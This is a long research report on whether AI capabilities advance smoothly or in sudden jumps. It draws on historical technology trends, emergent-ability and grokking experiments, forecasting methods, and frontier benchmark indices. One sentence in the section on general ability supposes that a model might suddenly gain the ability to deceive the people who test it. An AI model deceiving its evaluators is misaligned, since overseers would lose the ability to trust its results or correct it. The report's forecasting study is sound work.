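With the telegraph, the answer depends on the length of the message. Before 1858 the fastest ships took more than a week to carry news across the Atlantic. The first cable needed about 16 hours to transmit 98 words from Queen Victoria, and it failed after six weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures a message of 140 characters, a length its researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary, and gets 2,085 years. For a message of more than about 1,400 words, a ship would still have been faster. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) looks instead at how much information people could send how far, and finds no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015. (The page has known errors, which AI Impacts thinks are unlikely to affect that conclusion.)

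Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. After their discovery in 1911, the record temperature rose by about 0.4 degrees a year, and physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out anything above roughly 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 a ceramic reached about that limit. In 1987 a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of trend, and from then on the record rose by almost 6 degrees a year. There was no sign of this jump in the temperature trend, but the first ceramic was a warning because it belonged to a class of materials that nobody had expected to superconduct so well.

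Grace counts 15 trends whose growth rate changed abruptly at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. She says this was a quick check. If the pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than treat the jump as a one-off.

Penicillin shows that an invention can be famous without causing a jump. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use, and AI Impacts found no jump in progress on deaths or cases equal to ten years at the previous rate. Doctors had used mercury, and then a drug nicknamed the "magic bullet", which seems to have worked nearly as well as penicillin on patients who took it but was far more unpleasant. Penicillin therefore arrived during a period of rapid improvement, and its main added benefit was probably comfort, for which there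 is no good historical data.

### Chess and image recognition

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. The best program's rating rose in nearly a straight line from 1984 to 2018. The jump in the late 2000s mentioned earlier put ratings four years ahead of trend, partly because the association moved to faster computers. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, ran on purpose-built chips and was never on the list. The ratings therefore cover only programs that ordinary users could run, and a single well-funded project could have been years ahead of them without appearing in the data.

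The image-recognition trend comes from ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label photographs. The best entry mislabeled 28.2% of them in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the error to 16.4%, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* still calculates a discontinuity of only three years from the raw error rate, four from its logarithm and six from its reciprocal.

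AI Impacts acknowledges that two earlier contests are hardly a trend. The raw error rate also could not have shown a ten-year jump. It had been falling by 2.4 points a year, so even a perfect program, going from 25.8% to zero, would have made just under 11 years of progress, or just under 10 after subtracting the year that passed. The other two measures don't have this limit, so AlexNet can fairly be called a few years ahead of a very uncertain trend, but it is not good evidence that AI progress is smooth.

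### What the jumps had in common

Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are useful qualities, such as a ship's size, that are not the product's main purpose. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Some of these jumps may have needed little more than a person willing to pay for something nobody else wanted. The Germans built the Paris Gun, which fired shells 25 miles into the air, mainly to frighten Parisians, and it was a poor weapon. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

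AI companies have been working hard on overall performance, so AI looks more like the smoother trends. The six trends that measured how well a product did its job had two discontinuities in total, and the three that measured value for money had none. These samples are small, and value for money is so hard to measure that the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

Nuclear weapons and the ceramic superconductor both depended on new physics. AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosives mainly to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and thinks the chain reaction mattered less. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* adds that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised it could, which suggests that such weapons had been worth building for some time before anyone knew they were possible. Byrnes expects the same of the undiscovered algorithm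 he thinks will lead to AGI. But new science seldom causes a jump. Grace guesses that the twentieth century had about 70 discoveries as important as these, though many didn't immediately lead to a new capability. Particle accelerators improved without ever jumping ten years ahead of trend.

Some jumps, including the atomic bomb, also needed a large project that was useless until it was nearly complete. A transatlantic telegraph cable, for example, could carry no messages until it reached both shores, and laying one that lasted took five attempts over nine years. The businessman Cyrus Field seems to have led every attempt, so the date of success may have depended on one man's persistence.

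Other jumps came from smooth progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. When two British airmen did this in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first to do it was bound to be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace points out that anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump. AI could produce similar jumps if a steadily improving skill, such as working for a long time without errors, suddenly made a whole job possible. Outsiders would have a fair chance of predicting such a jump if they tracked the skill as well as the job.

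### Choosing the curve

Whether a technology appears to have jumped ahead of trend can depend on the curve fitted to its earlier progress. In two measures of the size of Royal Navy battleships, AI Impacts finds 17 discontinuities, each equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, when it fits straight lines and exponentials, but none when it fits a hyperbola. Fitting a hyperbola also reduces the *Great Eastern*'s jump from 400 years to 11 or 13.

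A hyperbola, the explosive curve in Ord's table, reaches infinity at a finite date, which for battleships was in the late 1860s. Because the curve predicted infinitely large ships within about a decade, no ship of any size could have been a hundred years ahead of it. It was also a terrible forecast, given how long the *Great Eastern* remained the largest ship. The hyperbola does fit the earlier data better, so the 400-year figure is uncertain too, but a fit that rules out large jumps in advance can't be evidence that there weren't any. The same problem arises when someone fits a hyperbola to AI progress and reports that nothing has ever departed from it.

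In the comments on Sempere's post, the writer Gwern made the same complaint about hindsight as Yudkowsky, and added that a trend is little help if only a few specialists tracked it. Gwern asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had classed 12 of his 50 technologies as big discontinuities, so he had not overlooked every jump, and that if hindsight did hide some, the true share would be even higher. That answers the objection about counting jumps, but the Aztecs had no news of European shipbuilding, and no study of ship sizes can measure how common that kind of surprise is.

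### Do bridges say anything about AGI?

In their 2021 debate, Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky and several colleagues argued about whether this evidence matters. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, said that whether there is an algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning that needs little compute is a fact about the world, and he couldn't see why it should have anything to do with the lengths of bridges. Yudkowsky compared using this evidence to living among the first hominids and estimating the odds that a species will leave the atmosphere from the heights at which various species fly. He expected the method to end in "reference class tennis", where each side keeps offering the comparison that suits it.

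Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, answered that the study's only assumption is that people try hard to improve both bridges and AI. It measures how often people who put a lot of resources into something find an idea that beats everything before it by a wide margin. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the debate, added that very large leaps have been rare in computer science too. He expects AI to speed up its own development, and thinks a huge leap in algorithms at exactly the same time would be a "separate, additional miracle".

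Cotra's version of the argument survives Bensinger's objection. Bridges can't show whether a simple algorithm exists, but the history of technology is weak evidence of how often a crowd of well-funded people overlooks one. Somebody who knew that AGI needed an entirely different method from today's should mostly ignore that evidence, just as a physicist in 1939 should have paid more attention to the energy in a uranium nucleus than to the history of gunpowder. There is less reason to depart from the historical average if you think AGI will come from improving present systems.

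### A rough probability

About 14% of the total progress in the trends AI Impacts studied came from large, robust discontinuities. For AGI, this share is more relevant than how often the jumps occurred, because it bears on whether AI will pass the human level during one. A jump covers a lot of progress at once, so a given level of performance is much more likely to fall inside one than a given year is. The trends averaged about one such jump per thousand years, which would be a 1% chance of a jump in a given decade.

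The 14% needs a correction for the way AI Impacts picked its trends. If 8% of ordinary technologies have such a jump, as Sempere guessed, against 32% of the selected trends, the estimate becomes

14% × (8 ÷ 32) = 3.5%

With Sempere's looser count of 24%, it would be about 10%. Both figures assume that AI is as prone to jumps as the average technology, that human level is an arbitrary point on its progress curve, and that ordinary technologies that jump make as much of their progress in jumps as the selected ones did. Sempere gave AI a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity, but that covers the whole history of the field, and he says he reached the figure by feel.

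These numbers are less reassuring than they look, because a hundred-year jump is far harder to make in a fast-moving field. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13, so a hundred years of progress at that pace was small. A quantity that doubles every year would have to grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ at once to make a jump of the same length. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, a commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* imagined a secret American project that had spent a trillion dollars on AI, ten thousand times the cost of the largest known projects. Given how fast spending on computing power was then growing, the commenter put the discontinuity at slightly under four years. AI Impacts did not set out to count jumps that short, so its study would have left this one out, although it would have astonished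 governments around the world. For AI, the jumps worth worrying about may be only a few years long.

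## Experiments on whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

The history of ships and explosives gives only indirect evidence of how AI will behave, but researchers can also experiment on AI itself. They train a series of language models using the same method, each larger than the last, and test what each can do. If abilities tend to appear without warning, even the people training the models could be surprised.

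### What grows, and what falls smoothly

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its developers can increase the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of text, and the computing power, measured in arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so doubling both the parameters and the text takes four times the computing power.

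The usual measure of prediction error is the loss. If a model gave the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, in units called nats, and researchers average this over a great many tokens. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common formula for how the loss depends on computing power *C*:

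loss = *c* ÷ *C*^*γ* + *h*

Here *h* is the error that no amount of computing power removes, and *c* and *γ* are constants that researchers fit to the data. If *γ* were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power would remove about 11% of the error above *h*.

The loss falls smoothly partly because it is an average. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that a skill such as arithmetic affects so few tokens that learning it would barely change the average. A developer can therefore forecast the loss of a much larger model quite well without knowing whether the model will be able to do arithmetic.

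### The sharp rises of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) began the dispute about sudden abilities. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and it collected dozens of examples. Typically, scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply.

OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached 13 billion parameters. The threshold for Google's LaMDA models was 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models did no better than guessing when trained with about 10²² operations, but much better when trained with 30 to 50 times as many.

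Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design but 540 billion parameters. Even with all of their own results, GPT-3's developers could not tell whether the design was wrong or the model was too small.

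The charts did exaggerate the suddenness. The GPT-3 models that researchers could query came in four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. Ruan and colleagues note that with so few points, a steep but smooth curve can look like a step. The charts also plot scores against computing power, whereas this report defines a discontinuity as a jump over time. If the computing power used in training runs grew fourfold a year, a rise that required a tenfold increase would take about 20 months.

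### The ten-token answer

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the sharp rises came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

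| Accuracy per token | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers correct | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

A model with 50% accuracy on each token would get one answer in a thousand right, so a test with a hundred questions would probably show zero. Steady improvement on single tokens then looks like a long period of failure followed by a rapid rise. Errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

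"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability can come from how answers are scored. The researchers had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two strict scoring rules. The researchers also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

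Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They warned in their paper that exact matching could disguise gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that the loss improved while the scores stayed flat. But they also pointed out that abilities had emerged on classification tests, where there is no long answer to get wrong.

The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues explains a lot, but strict scoring is often appropriate. A computer program with one wrong token may not run, and a bank transfer that is 95% correct is not acceptable. If a job takes 100 steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate for the whole job from 37% to 90%.

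Usefulness still jumps under the ten-token argument, but people can see the jump coming if they measure the probability that a model gives to each correct token. A laboratory can check this before a model is finished, while an outsider who sees only which tasks released models pass or fail may get no warning.

Some abilities still appear abruptly under gradual scoring, so strict scoring cannot account for every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested three models of different sizes on 12 tests throughout training. Scores on eight tests improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exams, the probability the models gave to the correct choice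 also started to rise only at that point.

### Sudden changes inside the network

The clearest sudden changes appear within a single network as it trains. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial problems with exact rules. A network could memorise its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones, then learn to solve the new ones perfectly after much more training. The researchers called this late generalisation grokking.

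One such problem is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes how researchers worked out the algorithm a small network had learned for this problem, which represents numbers as waves of a few particular frequencies. They then measured how the network performed without those frequencies, and with only those. Both measures showed continuous progress before the visible jump, so the general method was forming while the network still relied on memorised answers.

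That result is less reassuring than it is often taken to be, because the researchers knew what to measure only after they had reverse-engineered the finished network. Nobody had such a measure beforehand, so even an insider watching the ordinary test score would have been surprised.

Language models go through a similar change early in training. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, small mechanisms that find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. For example, after "Mr Dursley" has appeared once, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mr" appears. In models with more than one layer, induction heads form abruptly after training on between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

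Over the same period, the models become much better at using what they have read. Olsson and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The loss on the later token was lower by less than 0.15 nats before the change and by about 0.4 nats after it. Roughly speaking, the extra context raised the probability of the correct token by at most 16% before and by about half after.

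This example lends some support to the view that general ability will jump, because learning from context helps with nearly every task, and the change is large enough to show as a bump in the overall loss. But the change happened at about the same point in models of many sizes, so anyone who had trained a small model would have known when to expect it in a large one. In large models it was over after 1% or 2% of the training run, long before anyone would have released the model.

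Chance can also affect whether and when a model gains an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined language models of five sizes, with ten copies of each size that differed in their random starting values. Some of the smaller copies never learned a simple repetition task, and the others learned it abruptly, at unpredictable times. All the copies of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. When the researchers took a model's newly learned attention patterns (which earlier tokens it consults) and imposed them on the version saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared immediately.

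In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes and tested them on adding numbers longer than any in their training. Models of the same size differed only in the random choices made in training, yet at many sizes they fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. The groups remained distinct when performance was scored on a continuous scale. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

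Suppose 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of models succeed at four successive sizes. The typical model fails at the first two sizes and succeeds at the last two, so a developer who trains one model per size will probably see a sudden breakthrough, even though the chance of success rises by the same amount each time. Large companies are in roughly this position because a full-size training run costs too much to repeat just to gather statistics. However, these experiments used tiny models or partly reset versions of small ones, and nobody has checked whether the largest models depend as much on luck.

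### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Performance on a task is fairly easy to forecast once models have started to succeed at it. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's coding performance from models trained with a thousandth of its computing power. Forecasting is harder when every existing model fails at the task, because scores that are all zero show no trend. Researchers have tried several ways to make forecasts in such cases.

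Ruan and colleagues studied about a hundred existing models and found that three factors explained about 97% of the variation in their scores on standard tests. When they related those factors to performance on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, they got smooth S-shaped curves. They published their predictions in May 2024, and these held up well when they checked them against newly released models that September. But some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance, so the researchers were predicting a steep improvement more than the first appearance of an ability.

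In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that failed at a task and trained them further on it. This extra training makes the ability appear in weaker models, and with more of it, the ability appears in even weaker ones. The researchers measured how the point at which the ability appears shifts with the amount of extra training, and used this to estimate where it would appear with none.

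They counted a prediction as successful if it fell within 0.1 nats of the true point, which is less strict than it sounds. On a hard programming test, they predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed about 0.15 nats beyond the largest existing one, which they estimated would take 325 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats would put the necessary size off by a factor of nearly three. Most of their errors on the easier tests were much smaller.

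The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found suggests a simpler way to predict when an ability will appear. If the ability appears at a loss of 2.2, a developer can use the smooth loss curve to calculate how large a model must be to reach that loss. But someone has to train a model past the threshold to discover where it is, so the first laboratory to reach it can't use this method to predict the ability. Later laboratories can, but only for models with the same data and design.

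The longest-range forecasts so far come from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers make a test easier by degrees, for instance by showing the model part of a worked solution, until even weak models get some answers right. Giving more help has much the same effect as using a larger model, so they fit a single curve to both and use it to predict what a large model would score with no help. In one trial, the true score was 12%. An ordinary forecast based on two small models predicted nearly 100%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 percentage points.

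| Method | How far ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Many existing models (Ruan and colleagues) | From models at the level of Llama-2-7B to one with 58 times as many parameters | Much smaller than in forecasts from computing power alone |
| Extra training on the task (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computing power, depending on the test | Within 0.1 nats of loss |
| Loss threshold (Du and colleagues) | None for the first model to cross it | Threshold near 2.2 on all four tests |
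| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times the computing power, on school mathematics | Within 3 percentage points; median of 4.3 across several tests and model families |

If training runs grew fourfold a year, the method of Snell and colleagues would give six months to a year of notice, and hints would give five years. The five-year figure calls for some caution because the model in that forecast had already been trained, using about a third of the computing power of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. The researchers also had to train several copies at most sizes. When they used only the original models, mostly one per size, their average error across all forecasts for that series rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

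Simple trends usually don't predict task performance well either. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance, after suitable transformation, closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that scaling laws from small models offer limited insight into larger ones. The results with hints suggest that this conclusion is too pessimistic for tasks that people know how to solve.

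### Abilities that models gain by practice

Most of these experiments concern models that learn from existing text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This technique produced reasoning models, which brought another jump in ability.

Progress in reinforcement learning can be very predictable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that an S-shaped curve fitted to the early part of a training run closely matches the final performance. But each training method has its own ceiling, and a method that looks better in small experiments can turn out worse in large ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that forecasts are highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the computing power already used, but less steady in coding and planning.

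An ability can also appear very abruptly during training. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, gave a small model puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so that it could not have seen any solutions. It failed every puzzle, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because it never produced one. So the researchers first gave partial credit, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then it found the key strategy and soon solved nearly all of them.

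Anyone who extended the curve at step 400 would have forecast continued failure, including insiders who watched only the success rate. This result is the best experimental analogue of a project that looks hopeless until it works. However, the puzzles were all from one family and shared a strategy, so finding that strategy solved them all together, whereas most real jobs need many different skills.

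*Before They Can Solve* (2026) describes a way to judge a coding model before this kind of training, by testing it with records of successful work by already trained agents. Across ten pairs of models, the resulting rankings closely matched how well the models did after training. Like the hints of van Adrichem and colleagues, the method works only if a person or model has already done the task. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect suitable worked solutions to become harder to find as models improve. No such solutions would exist for abilities beyond those of any person or existing model.

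### From one task to general ability

Progress can be smooth overall even when gains on single tasks are sudden. If there were 200 abilities, each appearing all at once, and models gained ten of them with every doubling in size, the average score would rise by 5 percentage points per doubling. Real data show something similar. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports that researchers have been able to predict average scores across many tests, but that results on individual tasks are noisy.

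The average would jump if many abilities depended on the same missing part and a model acquired it. Induction heads were such a part, so this is possible. Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution amounts to a claim that another such part exists between today's systems and AGI. Scaling experiments can't rule that out, because they can reveal a shared part only after some model has acquired it. Even if the average rises smoothly, a dangerous ability, such as deceiving the people who test the model, could still appear suddenly.

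The experiments are even less useful for predicting the effects of new methods, because each scaling curve describes only one way of building and training a model. Snell and colleagues warn that their predictions may not carry over to models with a different design. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the same model went from solving none of the puzzles to solving nearly all of them because the researchers changed how they rewarded it. No one could have predicted that from data on the old procedure, however much they had. The brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects would differ far more from current models than one reward scheme differs from another.

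Once such an algorithm existed, though, its inventors could train small versions and extrapolate from the results, as developers do now. If it scaled as regularly as language models do, they might know roughly how good the full-sized version would be months before they built it, while everyone else would still be extrapolating from the old kind of model.

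## Measured progress of frontier models: smooth trends, faster trends and jumps

Researchers have to follow frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, over several years to see whether AI progress jumps from one season to the next. Scaling experiments can't show this. No single test stays useful for that long, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best models get close to the maximum score, and the scores stop changing. Nearly every 2023 model would have scored zero on a test hard enough to distinguish between 2026 models.

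### Two ways to measure progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by linking tests through the models that took them. If models A and B took an easy test, and B and C took a hard one, B's two results show how much harder the second test is. One can then compare A with C, although they never took the same test. Epoch assumes that a model's expected score on a test follows an S-curve:

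score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50% on the test. Epoch estimates all these values together from the known scores, so nobody sets a test's difficulty by hand.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. It intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Old scores shift a little whenever new results come in. Companies can also tune their models to well-known tests, which makes some models look better than they are.

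Because test scores follow an S-curve, a sharp rise on one test often reflects smooth progress rather than a jump in capability. If capability rises by a steady 14 points a year, the score on a test where *a* is 0.5 will go from 10% to 90% in seven and a half months, and will change very little before or after.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in human working time instead. It gives models tasks, many of them in software engineering, and compares their success with how long each task takes a person. The chance of success follows another S-curve:

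1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*α* + *β* log₁₀ *T*)))

*T* is the time a person needs for the task, and *β* is negative because models do worse on longer tasks. The time horizon is the *T* at which the model succeeds half the time, where *α* + *β* log₁₀ *T* equals zero. For example, if *T* is in minutes, *α* is 4 and *β* is −2, the horizon is 100 minutes. The same model would complete 88% of ten-minute tasks, but only 12% of tasks that take a person 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

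### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML. The slowest curve was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated this.

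Like AI Impacts, the researchers judge a curve only on points it has not already been fitted to. But they chose their eight curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had mattered.

On three of the metrics, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely. On WeirdML, a single straight line forecast best. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup companies have not been training for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect.

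The three metrics that showed faster progress all focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the rate at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. Its data can also be used to measure the jump by AI Impacts' method. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, the older trend line stood at 132.6. One of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6, about eight months ahead of that line. In December the full o1 scored 142.7, about 16 months ahead, so the jump came in two steps of roughly eight months each.

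It would have been hard to recognise from the first step alone. Epoch later calculated that the 90% range for the next model on the old trend went up to almost 138 in September 2024, so o1-mini was still inside it, while the full o1 was well outside. The date of the bend still depends on the method. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and that growth in METR's time horizon became 40% faster that October.

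Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models set a new record on the ECI. None was more than about six weeks ahead of the line Epoch fitted to all 13. Models are bound to be fairly close to a line fitted to them, but a jump of a year would still have stood out. Progress on this index has been fast and even since the bend.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a jump since then is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected companies so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the model scored 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models. That trend had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so the discontinuity was equal to about five months of progress at that rate.

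Anthropic also calculated how much faster its models were improving. If the trend bends at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it bends at Opus 4.6, released in February, the rate rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on one model that came out two months after the previous one, though such a rate would be alarming if it lasted.

The choice of benchmarks could explain some of the gap. *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the research group, notes that Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. If Anthropic's researchers work towards those internal tests, the scores will tend to overstate its models' abilities.

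Outside evidence confirms a jump in at least one field, cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a software weakness. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

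Many outsiders had concluded that the two models were about equally good. Some relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. Others used tests on which both models already scored close to the maximum. Mythos Preview's lead became clear only after researchers published harder tests.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. This increase is weaker evidence of a jump in capability than it looks, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the effort put into searching had jumped too. In curl, a piece of software that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and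 raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model was a major advance at exploiting vulnerabilities, but that earlier models had already been very good at finding them.

Anthropic credited the jump to its human researchers and gave no details. Size is another likely cause, since leaked material described Mythos Preview as the first of a new class of models larger than Opus. A company that moves to a larger class gets a one-time gain over its own earlier models, even if its methods improve no faster than before. Outsiders can only guess how much computing power the model took to train, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of better methods.

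If AI had started to speed up AI research, the gain should have continued. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend. That is weak evidence against a continuing gain, because Opus 4.7 was from a smaller class and Mythos Preview had little time to help with it. The following months provide better evidence, because the record on Epoch's public index rose only from 161.7 in late April to 162.5 in mid-August, while the trend line rose by more than four points. At the lower of Anthropic's two faster rates, the record would have risen by about nine points. So up to August there was no sign of a lasting acceleration in released models, and a one-time gain fits the data best.

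That public index has no entry for Mythos Preview. Someone who followed only the general index would have seen GPT-5.5 Pro and then Claude Fable 5 score close to the trend line, and no jump in the spring of 2026.

Epoch's September data also end too early to include GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The trend line reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174 for the next record. A score in that range would be on trend, and a model would need about 182 to be a year ahead. On another index with a different scale, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released eight weeks earlier, and below Claude Fable 5.1. In November it ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2. A ranking can't show whether either model was ahead of trend, but the two companies keep passing each other, which gives no hint that one has pulled far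 ahead.

### Waves and tides in ordinary work

An index made mostly of exam questions and programming problems might miss sudden changes in what AI can do at work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes directly in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. In a crashing wave, models suddenly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, so the people who do those tasks get little warning. In a rising tide, success rates improve a little on all tasks at once.

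The researchers, most of them at MIT, started from the US Department of Labor's list of job tasks. They kept the tasks that involve text and that GPT-4 estimated a language model could speed up by at least 10%. They wrote 12,078 realistic examples covering 6,648 tasks and had five models from a pool of 41 attempt each example. People with experience of the job gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 meant a manager would accept the work without edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better.

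Across all the models, 60% of the answers got at least a 7, about 50% got at least an 8, and 27% got a 9. Task length made surprisingly little difference. The success rate was about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long, and in roughly half of the job families, length had no statistically detectable effect. Newer frontier models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, as the tide picture predicts.

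Progress was still quick. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models rose from about 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length, though they regard this as a fast scenario.

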